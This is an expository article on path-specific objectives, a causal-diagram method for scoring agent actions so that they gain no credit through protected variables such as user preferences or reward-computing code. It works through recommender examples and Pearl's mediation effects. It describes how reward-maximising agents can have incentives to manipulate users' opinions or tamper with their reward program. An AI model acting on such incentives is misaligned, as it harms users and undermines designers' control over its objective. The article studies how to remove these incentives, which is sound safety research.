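# Path-specific objectives: removing an agent's incentive to act through chosen causal paths, and the incentives that remain

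## The problem, and the causal diagrams used to state it

A path-specific objective is a rule for scoring the actions of an artificial agent, meaning a system that picks its actions to maximise a numerical reward. It gives an action credit only for effects that reach the reward along permitted causal paths, whereas an ordinary objective gives credit for all the reward the action leads to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) named the method and gave its general form in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They aimed to train agents that have no reason to increase their reward by using some sensitive part of the world, such as a person's beliefs or the machinery that computes the reward.

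The standard example is a content recommender that chooses posts and is rewarded for each click. Its designers hope it will learn what each user likes and supply more of it. But posts also change what people like, and users with predictable tastes are easier to serve, so the system can also gain clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. This is an argument about which behaviour the reward favours, not a measurement of any real platform.

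Leaving tastes out of the reward doesn't remove the agent's incentive to change them. The reward here already counts only clicks, but tastes affect clicks, so changing tastes still increases the reward. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that omitting a variable from the reward leaves the incentive in place whenever that variable interacts with something the reward does count. Adding a term that rewards the right tastes would require somebody to specify which tastes people ought to have. It would be better if the agent had nothing to gain by changing variables like this (called "protected variables" from here on, and "delicate state" in the 2022 paper).

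Stating that wish precisely takes a language in which "gaining clicks by way of tastes" has a definite meaning. Causal diagrams supply one.

### Diagrams, models and counterfactual values

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct causal influence. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, and utility nodes represent the quantities whose sum it maximises. The remaining nodes are chance variables, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do once trained on a given objective.

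The smallest useful diagram of the recommender has a decision $D$ (which posts to show), a chance variable $O$ (the user's opinions after seeing them) and a utility $U$ (clicks). The arrows are $D \to O$, $D \to U$ and $O \to U$. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more attractive than others, and indirectly, through their effect on the user's opinions.

The diagram shows which variables influence which, but not how strong each influence is or whether it is positive or negative. A structural causal influence model adds this information by giving the graph a function for every variable except the decision, a random input for each variable, and a probability distribution under which these inputs are independent. In the recommender, $O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O)$ and $U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U)$. The inputs $\varepsilon$ are the only source of randomness, so their values and the decision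 together determine every other variable. The decision gets its function when the agent adopts a policy $\pi$, a rule that maps the agent's observations (and perhaps a random input) to a choice. The result is an ordinary structural causal model of the type that Judea Pearl developed.

Keeping the randomness separate lets us replay the same circumstances under a different action. The operation $do(D=d)$ replaces the function that sets $D$ with the constant $d$ and leaves every other function unchanged. We write $O_d$ for the opinions the user would have had if the system had shown posts $d$, with the same random inputs. We can also nest these values. For example, $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the posts actually shown would get if the user had the opinions that posts $d$ would have produced, so the hypothetical action affects $U$ only through $O$.

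Some invented numbers may help. Suppose the user starts with mild opinions, political posts make those opinions strong, and apolitical posts leave them mild. The chance of a click depends on the post and on the opinions:

| User's opinions | Political post | Apolitical post |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Showing political posts yields 0.6, since the user's opinions become strong, while showing apolitical posts yields 0.4, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. If $d$ is "apolitical", $U_{O_d}$ under that policy is 0.3, the value of showing a political post to a user whose opinions are still mild. The other half of the 0.6 comes from changing the user's opinions. No actual run of this system would combine a political post with the opinions that result from apolitical ones, but the model still defines a value for that case.

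### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues turn that comparison into a definition. In a model with a single decision there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, in the situation where the agent observes $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if for all optimal policies $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,].$$

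With several utility nodes, $U$ is their sum. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if everything stayed the same except that $X$ took the value it would have had under another decision $d$. An earlier version in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) is more explicit about $d$, requiring the inequality to hold for some alternative decision in some situation with positive probability. The inequality means that if the agent could choose its influence on $X$ separately from all its other influence on the world, that choice would matter to its utility. It holds in the example, where the two sides are 0.3 and 0.6.

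The two sides of the inequality can differ in either direction. Suppose political posts drew many clicks directly but slowly put users off. The optimal policy might show them anyway and lose some clicks through opinions. The left-hand side would then be larger, and there would still be an incentive on opinions under the definition, because utility still depends on what happens to them. The definition excludes changes that make no difference to utility. If an optimal policy always alters $X$ in the same way but $X$ has no effect on utility, the alteration is a side effect and there is no incentive on $X$. In mediation analysis, the difference between the two sides is called Pearl's natural indirect effect of $D$ on $U$ through $X$.

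The definition replaced a looser one from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), under which an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable it would benefit from setting at will. Carey and colleagues objected that this counts things the agent cannot bring about. For example, any chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, so the older definition gives it an incentive on that resignation even when none of its moves could bring it about. The newer definition includes only values of $X$ that some available decision would produce, so it is a better guide to what an agent will do.

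### Reading the incentive off the graph

Computing these expectations requires the full model, which designers rarely have, and often they know only the graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph is enough to tell whether a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$. It does if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$, written $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$, where a dashed arrow stands for a chain of any number of arrows.

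"Admits" means that at least one model with this graph has the incentive. One direction of the theorem therefore rules out the incentive in every model with the graph. The other direction is much weaker, since it shows only that at least one such model has the incentive.

If no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to utility, then either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, so no decision changes $X$ and $X_d = X$, or none leads from $X$ to utility, so changing $X$ does not change utility. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$ for every setting of the random inputs, so the incentive is absent whatever the model's functions and probabilities are.

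When the path is present, Carey and colleagues prove that some model of the graph has the incentive by constructing one. Every variable is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0, so utility equals the decision. The optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but giving $X$ the value it would have had under the choice 0 reduces utility to 0. Another model of the same graph may lack the incentive. If the two rows of the table above were identical, so that mild and strong opinions led to the same clicks, the diagram could keep its arrow from opinions to clicks, but the recommender would gain nothing by influencing opinions. The absence of a path therefore rules out the incentive if the diagram is right, while the presence of one shows only that the incentive is possible, which is a reason to examine the model further.

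Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a fuller diagram of the recommender, in which the user's original opinions feed a model of those opinions, and the system uses that model to choose posts. Only clicks and the user's influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to utility. The original opinions strongly affect clicks, but they are not on such a path because the system's decision cannot change them. Everitt and colleagues then replace the reward for actual clicks with a reward for the clicks predicted by the model of the original opinions. Posts still influence opinions in the new diagram, but there is no longer an arrow from influenced opinions to utility, so the system has no incentive to influence them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, as the designers intended.

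*MONA* (2025) proposes training agents on multi-step tasks by rewarding each step on its own, partly through an overseer's approval. Its theoretical appendix uses the path criterion to compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an action comes with a control incentive on every later state and reward. With MONA, the incentive covers only the state that the action leads to directly and the two rewards for that step.

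Everitt and colleagues describe the test's limitations. It requires knowledge of the causal relationships, although in designed systems many of them follow from the design. A graph cannot distinguish a negligible incentive from an overwhelming one, and diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. The theorem also covers only a single decision. To apply it to an agent that acts repeatedly, one can fix in advance the policy the agent will follow later and treat the present choice as the only decision.

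### Responding to a variable without steering it

An agent's decision can also depend on a variable the agent cannot change. Everitt and colleagues define a response incentive to describe such dependence. A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention $do(X=x)$ would change the decision for some setting of the random inputs, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. $X$ has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to it.

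A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains after deleting the arrows into the decision from observations that cannot help. An observation cannot help if it carries no information about the utility the agent can affect once the agent has its other observations. The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, gender has no bearing on grades, so its arrow is deleted. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the high school affects the grade, so the path from race through high school to the prediction remains. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race even though the predictor never observes race. Removing the predictor's access to the high school removes the incentive. In other systems, the designer wants a response incentive. For example,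 an AI system ought to respond to its shutdown button.

Control incentives concern variables downstream of a decision, and response incentives concern variables upstream of it. Since the graph has no cycles, no chance variable can have both with respect to the same decision, but it can easily have both over a series of decisions. For example, a user's tastes this evening are partly the result of yesterday's recommendations and are also the best evidence for what to recommend tomorrow. A good recommender should respond to those tastes without having an incentive to steer them, so an objective that made it ignore tastes altogether would be a poor solution.

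### Withholding credit, and where the idea came from

A path-specific objective removes the control incentive by scoring each action as if the protected variable had taken the value it would have under some default action, while the action's other effects play out as usual. If apolitical posts are the default in the example above, political posts now score 0.3, because the objective gives no credit for the clicks that came from stronger opinions. Apolitical posts score 0.4, so the agent shows those. The objective does not penalise changes in opinion, so if users with mild opinions clicked on political posts at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the agent would show political posts and opinions would harden as a side effect. An impact penalty, which penalises the agent for changing a variable whatever the reason, would lower the score of political posts in both cases. *Towards Causal Foundations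 of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) summarises impact measures as "(Try to) avoid change" and path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change".

The idea is older than the formal definitions of incentives given above. In 2016 Taylor published *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a short post that credits Chris Olah with the original idea and Taylor with helping to formalise it. Its first example is an AI system that maximises its reward signal while ignoring any effect through the source code of the program that computes the reward. Such a system would gain nothing by rewriting that code. Taylor then works through cases involving shutdown buttons, and warns that the channel would be hard to define precisely in any practical application.

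Pearl defined path-specific effects in 2001. They measure a cause's effect along some causal paths and not others, and medical researchers use them to separate the ways in which a treatment acts. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers formally defined when an agent has an incentive to influence something. Farquhar and colleagues combined the two ideas by taking Pearl's path-specific effect as the quantity to maximise and using the graphical test to show that this removes the agent's incentive to influence the protected variable. Taylor's version mostly dealt with one-step decisions, while theirs covers many steps, during which protected and unprotected variables affect each other. They also showed that several proposals other researchers had made separately, against reward tampering and against the manipulation of preferences, are special cases of the same method. They add that all of these proposals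 rely on a previously unstated assumption, that influence not aimed at the protected variable will not harm it.

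## Choosing which variables the agent may not use as a means

The designer of a path-specific objective must first decide which variables to protect, and a causal diagram cannot settle that choice. Farquhar and colleagues propose three tests. A variable is "subtle" if it is hard to write a reward for, "manipulable" if deliberate action can easily do harm through it, and "stable" if influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. A variable that is both subtle and manipulable is a candidate for protection. Whether protecting it makes the agent safe depends on its stability.

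A variable that is only manipulable or only subtle doesn't need this treatment. A recommender might use a lot of bandwidth, but if its designers know what bandwidth costs them, they can include that cost in the reward and let the agent manage its use. If deliberate action could do little damage through a variable, an incentive to influence it would not be very dangerous, even if the variable were hard to score. Farquhar and colleagues count influence as deliberate when the agent has an incentive to influence the variable and does influence it. This definition applies to software, and designers can use it without knowing how the agent works inside.

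The paper's example of something manipulable but stable is a puzzle box. It opens easily when pressed in the right spots, but fumbling with it, or even using it as a mallet, won't open it. The paper also compares the distinction to the one between safety and security in computing. Making users type "Delete my_repo" before they erase a code repository prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password helps with both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that already withstand accidents but not attacks, because these objectives remove the agent's reason to attack.

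Stability is the hardest of the three properties to establish. Farquhar and colleagues call proving it an open challenge, though one example of ordinary behaviour with bad results is enough to disprove it. For any manipulable variable, some course of action will harm it, and an agent might take that course for unrelated reasons, so stability is a matter of degree and depends on which behaviours are likely. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for things a designer can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political views. They don't test their hypothesis about political views, and in their own simulation, users' tastes drift even when the recommender has no incentive to change them.

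### Five reasons a reward may be unavailable

Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a variable might be hard to reward. One is that there may be no defensible way to rank its values. A designer could reward a recommender for moving users towards the political centre or any other position, but there may be no correct ranking of political views, and even if there were, it might be unethical to build it into a system.

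A variable can also be too vague, which means that its values can be ranked but we wouldn't trust the designers to write the ranking down correctly. Mood is a plausible example. Most people would rather be cheerful than miserable, but to write a formula for mood, the designers would have to decide how much sadness a good film is worth, and the agent would exploit any mistake. Other researchers try to learn such rewards from human judgements.

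Sometimes the designer knows exactly what to reward but cannot enforce it. Suppose the protected variable is the program that computes the reward. The designer could easily add a penalty for tampering with the program, but the same program has to apply the penalty, and an agent that has rewritten the program may have removed the penalty.

The law may forbid a reward even if the designer could write and enforce it. A trading agent can profit by pushing up the price of an asset it holds, but deliberately influencing that price may be market manipulation. The legal line is less definite than it seems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that there is no consistent rationale for why some trading practices are legal and others are not.

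The last reason designers may withhold a reward is to keep roles separate in a larger system. For example, a second agent may rely on some measure of the first agent's performance, which would be less useful if the first agent were trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the way we may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

Better methods of learning rewards from people could remove one of these reasons by making a vague variable easier to score, and the designer might then no longer need to protect it. Such methods would make no difference to the trading agent or the judge, where the obstacle is a rule about what the agent should be trying to do.

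### Splitting the state at each time step

After choosing the variables, the designer has to represent that choice in the model. The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly is a Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) draw this process as a causal influence diagram in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Each state $S_{t+1}$ has arrows from the previous state $S_t$ and action $A_t$, each reward $R_t$ has an arrow from $S_t$, and the agent observes $S_t$ when it chooses $A_t$.

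Farquhar and colleagues split the state in two. At every time step $t$ there is an unprotected part $S_t$ and a protected part $Z_t$, which makes this a "factored" decision process. The diagram has two parallel rows of nodes running from left to right, with $S_0, S_1, S_2, \dots$ in one row and $Z_0, Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ in the other, and an action at each step. The arrows from one step to the next are

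$$S_t,\; Z_t,\; A_t \;\to\; S_{t+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_t,\; Z_t,\; A_t \;\to\; Z_{t+1}.$$

The reward can depend on both parts of the state, before and after the action, and on the action itself. The agent observes $S_t$, $Z_t$ and $R_t$ before choosing $A_t$.

The split takes some care because arrows run between the rows. An action can change the protected part directly, or it can change the unprotected part now and the protected part a step later. The protected part can likewise affect reward directly or by first changing the unprotected part. Some problems allow a simpler diagram. For example, work on reward tampering often drops the arrows from $Z_t$ to $S_{t+1}$, assuming that rewriting the reward program changes the rewards but does not directly change anything else.

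In the recommender that Farquhar and colleagues simulate, the protected part is a table of 100 numbers giving the chance that each of ten types of user clicks on each of ten types of article. The unprotected part is the users who turn up at a given step and a "loyalty" score for each type of user, which determines how often that type turns up. A click raises the score.

### One variable or several

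The table of click probabilities is labelled "preferences". In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) complain that researchers use this word for people's beliefs, moods and psychological traits as well as for their ranking of options. Farquhar and colleagues list how to "carve up reality" into variables among the limitations of their method.

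The way a designer carves things up can change what the agent does. Suppose a recommender can show a calm post or an outrageous one, and the default is the calm post. Outrageous posts make users angry and also give them a taste for outrage, and both effects increase clicks. With invented click rates, the two posts might score as follows:

| What the designer protects | Outrageous post | Calm post | Post shown |
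|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.4 | Outrageous |
| Taste only | 0.5 | 0.4 | Outrageous |
| Taste and mood | 0.3 | 0.4 | Calm |

If "preferences" is a single variable that includes mood, protecting it leads the agent to show the calm post. If the designer separates taste from mood and protects only taste, the agent still gains by making people angry. The designer could sincerely say of either system that it has no incentive to change users' preferences. But if the designer protects mood as well, a comedy channel would get no credit for clicks that came from putting its viewers in a good mood.

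Beliefs raise the same difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls it strange to say that a person's preferences have changed when only their beliefs about the world have. But a designer who models beliefs separately must also ensure that the system cannot gain by making them worse, for example by deceiving the user. Current methods for learning what people want mix preferences with beliefs, biases, passing wants and physical states such as hunger, so the paper uses the broader term "cognitive state" for whatever affects a person's evaluations.

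Even preferences in the narrow sense may be of several kinds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides them into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These can conflict, and it is unclear which should have authority. They are also hard to measure without affecting them, since people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them.

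A more basic worry is whether it means anything to set such a variable to a value. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reports Heckerman and Shachter's 1995 objection to Pearl's account of causal interventions. They asked what it would mean to intervene and change someone's sex, and proposed that a model should include explicit decisions representing the possible interventions. "Set the user's preferences to mild" has the same problem. A path-specific objective partly avoids it when the value comes from a default action, because "the preferences this user would have had if the system had shown something else" refers to something the system could have done. The designer still has to decide which aspects of the user count as preferences.

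### Who decides

Farquhar and colleagues protect a user's preferences but not their loyalty because they assume that trying to influence preferences is improper, while building loyalty through good service is fine. They acknowledge that choosing what to protect is a complicated ethical decision, and they give no procedure for making it.

The assumption about loyalty is open to challenge. The simulation's loyalty score measures how often users turn up, and a real platform can raise that number without serving them well. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts keeping people on a platform against their wishes, through its design, as a harm. On a single day, users may lose only the time to do their laundry, but the losses can add up to years of scrolling. If that's right, a designer should either protect loyalty too or split it into visits users are glad of and those they regret.

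The company that runs the system will usually decide which variables the agent may not use as a means. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, observe that companies design commercial recommenders in the platform's interest, to get people to click, buy and stay longer. A platform therefore has a reason to leave loyalty unprotected, whether or not it protects preferences. It also can't avoid the question by declining to choose, because recommendations influence users in any case. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that choosing a recommender implicitly means choosing to induce particular internal states in its users.

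Ashton and Franklin would give users a say in how systems change their preferences. They explicitly object to the path-specific method because some users welcome the way content changes their preferences, and causal analysis alone doesn't show which changes are welcome. They want systems to learn "meta-preferences", which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish they liked them. A system that could predict how a recommendation would change a user could ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Kanwal and Tran, who think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, also use meta-preferences to limit how far a system may change a person.

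People's meta-preferences seem a better basis for the decision than the designer's own opinion, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could influence these too, and so obtain permission for changes that serve its objective. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, which would be one way to check whether they welcome their loyalty to the platform. They add that platforms have a direct conflict of interest over some of the answers, and that respecting other answers may be unethical.

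Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes not be enough to identify which influence is legitimate. They describe a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this beforehand, but afterwards he would want the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. If the system instead showed him difficult music that he learned to love, many would side with the later Bob, although every number in the model could stay the same.

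### Drawing the line at covert influence

Restricting how the system influences people, instead of which part of them it influences, may not be easier. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, mention one definition of manipulation as influence that is both intentional and covert, and they count appeals to a user's biases and emotions as covert. A reader objected in the comments that avoiding "covert" influence is not a coherent goal for a recommender, because anything could appeal to the biases and emotions of the wrong person, so the classification would be subjective or depend on arbitrary social norms. The reader thought that Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries that separate a system from its surroundings, could still provide a roughly objective definition.

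Carroll and colleagues (2023) think that manipulation probably requires covertness, but they doubt that any test for covertness works in every context. A user may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and it's unclear which of these matters. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) treat covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails, since a guilt trip can be open and still be manipulative. Ashton and Franklin go further and hold that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works.

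Ward and colleagues' argument for path-specific objectives avoids part of this dispute. If manipulation has to be intentional, an agent that isn't trying to influence someone's preferences isn't manipulating them, whether or not the influence was covert. But the designer still has to decide what counts as a preference, and the reader's complaint about subjective judgement applies to that decision too.

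In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that many systems are useful precisely because they influence people. They are replying to proposals to treat all intentional influence on people as manipulation, which would let a designer protect everything about the user instead of judging which variables to protect. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what its students believe, and it would be effectively useless if it didn't act on its incentive to do so.

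## Writing the objective

Once a designer has decided what to protect, the next job is to find a formula that scores each action without counting what the action gains through the protected variable. An invented example is small enough to work through completely. A recommender picks either a calm post or an inflammatory one. The calm post leaves the user calm, and the inflammatory post makes the user agitated. The user's mood is the protected variable, and the expected number of clicks depends on both the post and the mood:

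| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 5 | 6 |
| Inflammatory post | 4 | 9 |

Calm users slightly prefer the calm post. Agitated users click more on either post, and much more on the inflammatory one.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $a$ be the action we are scoring and $\bar a$ the baseline action, which here is the calm post. $Z$ is the protected variable and $U$ is utility. The total effect of $a$ is the utility it leads to, minus the utility the baseline leads to:

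$$TE(a,\bar a) = \mathbb{E}[U_a] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a}].$$

The inflammatory post agitates the user and gets 9 clicks, while the calm post gets 5, so the total effect of the inflammatory post relative to the calm post is +4. Subtracting the same baseline from every action's score doesn't change their ranking, so an ordinary agent that maximises its score also maximises the total effect, and it shows the inflammatory post.

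To leave out the gain that comes through mood, we can use the natural direct effect, which Pearl defined in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001):

$$NDE(a,\bar a) = \mathbb{E}[U_{a,Z_{\bar a}}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a}].$$

The first term is the utility of taking action $a$ with $Z$ held at the value it would have under $\bar a$. An inflammatory post shown to a user who is still calm gets 4 clicks, so its direct effect is $4 - 5 = -1$. An agent that maximises the direct effect therefore shows the calm post, while the ordinary agent shows the inflammatory one.

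The word "natural" distinguishes this quantity from the controlled direct effect, which holds $Z$ at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. To find out whether the drug would still work if it stopped causing headaches, the manufacturer has to consider each patient with the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin wouldn't answer the question, because people also take aspirin for other reasons.

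The recommender has a similar problem with users who arrive agitated and would stay agitated after a calm post. For them $Z_{\bar a}$ is "agitated", so the inflammatory post scores 9 and the calm post scores 6. If the system can observe their mood, it shows them the inflammatory post. A controlled version that treated every user as calm would show them the calm post. The natural version gives the agent no credit for causing a mood, but it lets the agent respond to a mood it didn't cause. A designer who doesn't want to show inflammatory posts to users who are already agitated therefore has to change the reward.

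The natural indirect effect keeps the post at its baseline and changes the mood as if the system had shown the other post:

$$NIE(a,\bar a) = \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a,Z_a}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\bar a}].$$

A calm post shown to an agitated user gets 6 clicks, so the indirect effect of the inflammatory post is $6 - 5 = +1$. An experimenter can't isolate this effect by holding a variable constant, because the direct arrow from post to clicks has no variable on it to hold. Holding mood constant would block the indirect path, which is the one being measured. Pearl instead leaves the action at its baseline value and gives the mediator (the variable in between, here mood) the value it would have had under the other action.

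### Why the two effects do not add up

The direct effect of $-1$ and the indirect effect of $+1$ sum to zero, but the total effect is $+4$. The four missing clicks come from combining an inflammatory post with an agitated user. Agitation adds one click to a calm post and five to an inflammatory one. We calculated the direct effect for a calm user and the indirect effect for a calm post, so neither calculation used the 9 in the table.

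*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a fuller breakdown, due to VanderWeele, that has a separate term for this combination, the "mediated interaction". In the example it equals

$$9 - 6 - 4 + 5 = +4,$$

and the total effect is $-1 + 1 + 4$. The term disappears when the post and the mood contribute to clicks independently. In a linear model with $Z = \alpha A$ and $U = \beta Z + \gamma A$, for example, a one-unit change in $A$ has a direct effect of $\gamma$, an indirect effect of $\alpha\beta$, and a total effect equal to their sum.

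Pearl proves a relation that holds with or without such interactions:

$$TE(a,\bar a) = NDE(a,\bar a) - NIE(\bar a,a).$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change. We start with an inflammatory post and an agitated user, then calm the user without changing the post. Clicks fall from 9 to 4, so this effect is $-5$. Subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total effect, $-1 - (-5) = 4$. We can instead reverse the direct effect by replacing the inflammatory post with a calm one while the user stays agitated. Clicks fall from 9 to 6, so this effect is $-3$, and subtracting it from the indirect effect gives the same total, $1 - (-3) = 4$.

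So there are two reasonable measures of the inflammatory post's direct effect. It loses one click if the user is calm and gains three if the user is agitated. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects*, a philosophical analysis of Pearl's definitions, calls the first figure the "sufficient" direct effect and the second the "necessary" one. The sufficient effect is what changing the post would do if the mood stayed at its default. The necessary effect is what we would lose by changing the post back while the mood stayed as the inflammatory post had left it.

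If an objective subtracts the indirect effect from the total effect, the agent would still show the inflammatory post, because the result is $4 - 1 = +3$, the necessary direct effect. The subtraction removes the one click that agitation produces by itself but keeps the four that agitation and the inflammatory post produce together. A path-specific objective uses the sufficient effect, which excludes all five clicks.

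This rule can be severe. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. If a designer protected the state of the proteins, with no treatment as the baseline, an agent choosing treatments would see no benefit in this drug.

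Weinberger argues that when paths interact, it is misleading to think of path-specific effects as shares of a total, because no division can fully separate what each path contributes. It is better to think of each effect as how much a given change in the cause would alter the outcome if only that path transmitted the change. A designer who wants to ignore one path needs to know this, and it doesn't matter that the effects for different paths don't add up to the total.

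### Effects along a chosen set of paths

"Direct" and "indirect" are enough for a diagram with one mediator, but many questions involve several. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. A researcher who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The pneumonia, the headaches and the painkillers would still follow from the drug. This effect keeps some of AZT's indirect paths and blocks others, so it is neither the direct effect nor the indirect effect.

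Pearl's general definition covers such cases. The researcher chooses which edges of the graph $G$ to keep, and the kept edges form a subgraph $G'$. Each variable $V_i$ has a function $f_i$ that takes its parents' values and a random input. Pearl replaces it with

$$\bar f_i = f_i\big(\mathbf{pa}_i(G'),\; \overline{\mathbf{pa}}_i,\; \varepsilon_i\big),$$

where $\mathbf{pa}_i(G')$ are the values of the parents connected to $V_i$ by kept edges, and $\overline{\mathbf{pa}}_i$ are the values that the remaining parents would have had under the baseline action. The path-specific effect of $a$ is its total effect in this modified model.

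With a complete model, the calculation takes two runs. The first run uses the baseline action and records the value of every variable. The second run uses action $a$ with the same random inputs and computes the variables in causal order. Each variable's function takes its parents' new values along the kept edges and their recorded values along the cut edges. The path-specific effect is the utility in the second run minus the utility in the first.

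In the recommender, we cut the edge from post to mood. In the second run, the function for mood receives the calm post and the function for clicks receives the inflammatory one. The user stays calm, the inflammatory post gets 4 clicks, and the effect is $-1$. With only this edge cut, the path-specific effect is the natural direct effect.

In more complicated graphs, the definition can isolate effects that holding variables fixed cannot. In Pearl's example, a cause $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects both $W$ and the outcome $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. Suppose we want only the effect along the chain $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Then $W$ has to receive the new value of $Z$ while $Y$ receives the old one, so fixing $Z$ at either value would give the wrong quantity. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) describes a related idea called a "path intervention", which treats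 a variable as if it were set to a particular value, but only along one outgoing path.

### The objective and the assumed future policy

Statisticians had already used path-specific effects to choose actions. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) defines treatment policies that affect outcomes only through certain causal pathways, and *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) develops methods to learn the best such policy. In an example very close to the recommender, *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) proposes choosing advertisements by their direct effect, so that an advertisement gets no credit for confusing users or causing accidental clicks. The paper concedes that real interventions generally can't reproduce the direct effect, but treats it as a useful measure of which advertisement is preferable.

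Farquhar and colleagues needed a version of the objective for an agent that acts many times in a world whose state has an unprotected part $S_t$ and a protected part $Z_t$. They describe the 2018 work as focused on a single time step. Over many steps, the result of an action depends on later actions the agent hasn't chosen yet. They therefore score one action at a time and fix the later policy $\pi$ in advance, as the graphical test for incentives also requires. They set $\pi$ to the policy the agent currently expects its future self to follow, which leaves the present action $A_t$ as the only decision.

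Their Definition 5.1 then gives the path-specific objective for $A_t$. It requires a subgraph $G'$ of kept edges, a future policy $\pi$ and a default action $\bar a$, and it assigns to each action $a$ the score

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U},\varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}.$$

Here $SE_{G'}$ is Pearl's path-specific effect along $G'$, $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the rewards, and $\varepsilon$ represents all the random inputs. The subscript $\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}$ is the model in which the current action is $\bar a$ and $\pi$ determines the later actions. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score.

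### Proposition 1 and its proof

The definition allows any choice of edges. Proposition 1 in the same paper concerns one particular choice, which deletes the arrows

$$A_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$$

for the present step and every later one ($t' \ge t$). The proposition makes two claims. The first is that the resulting graph $G'$ admits no instrumental control incentive on the protected variable at any later step. The second is that the objective has a simple form. Apart from a constant, the score of action $a$ is

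$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\varepsilon),$$

the sum of rewards when the agent takes $a$ now and follows $\pi$ later, while the protected variable takes at every step the value it would have had if the agent had started with $\bar a$.

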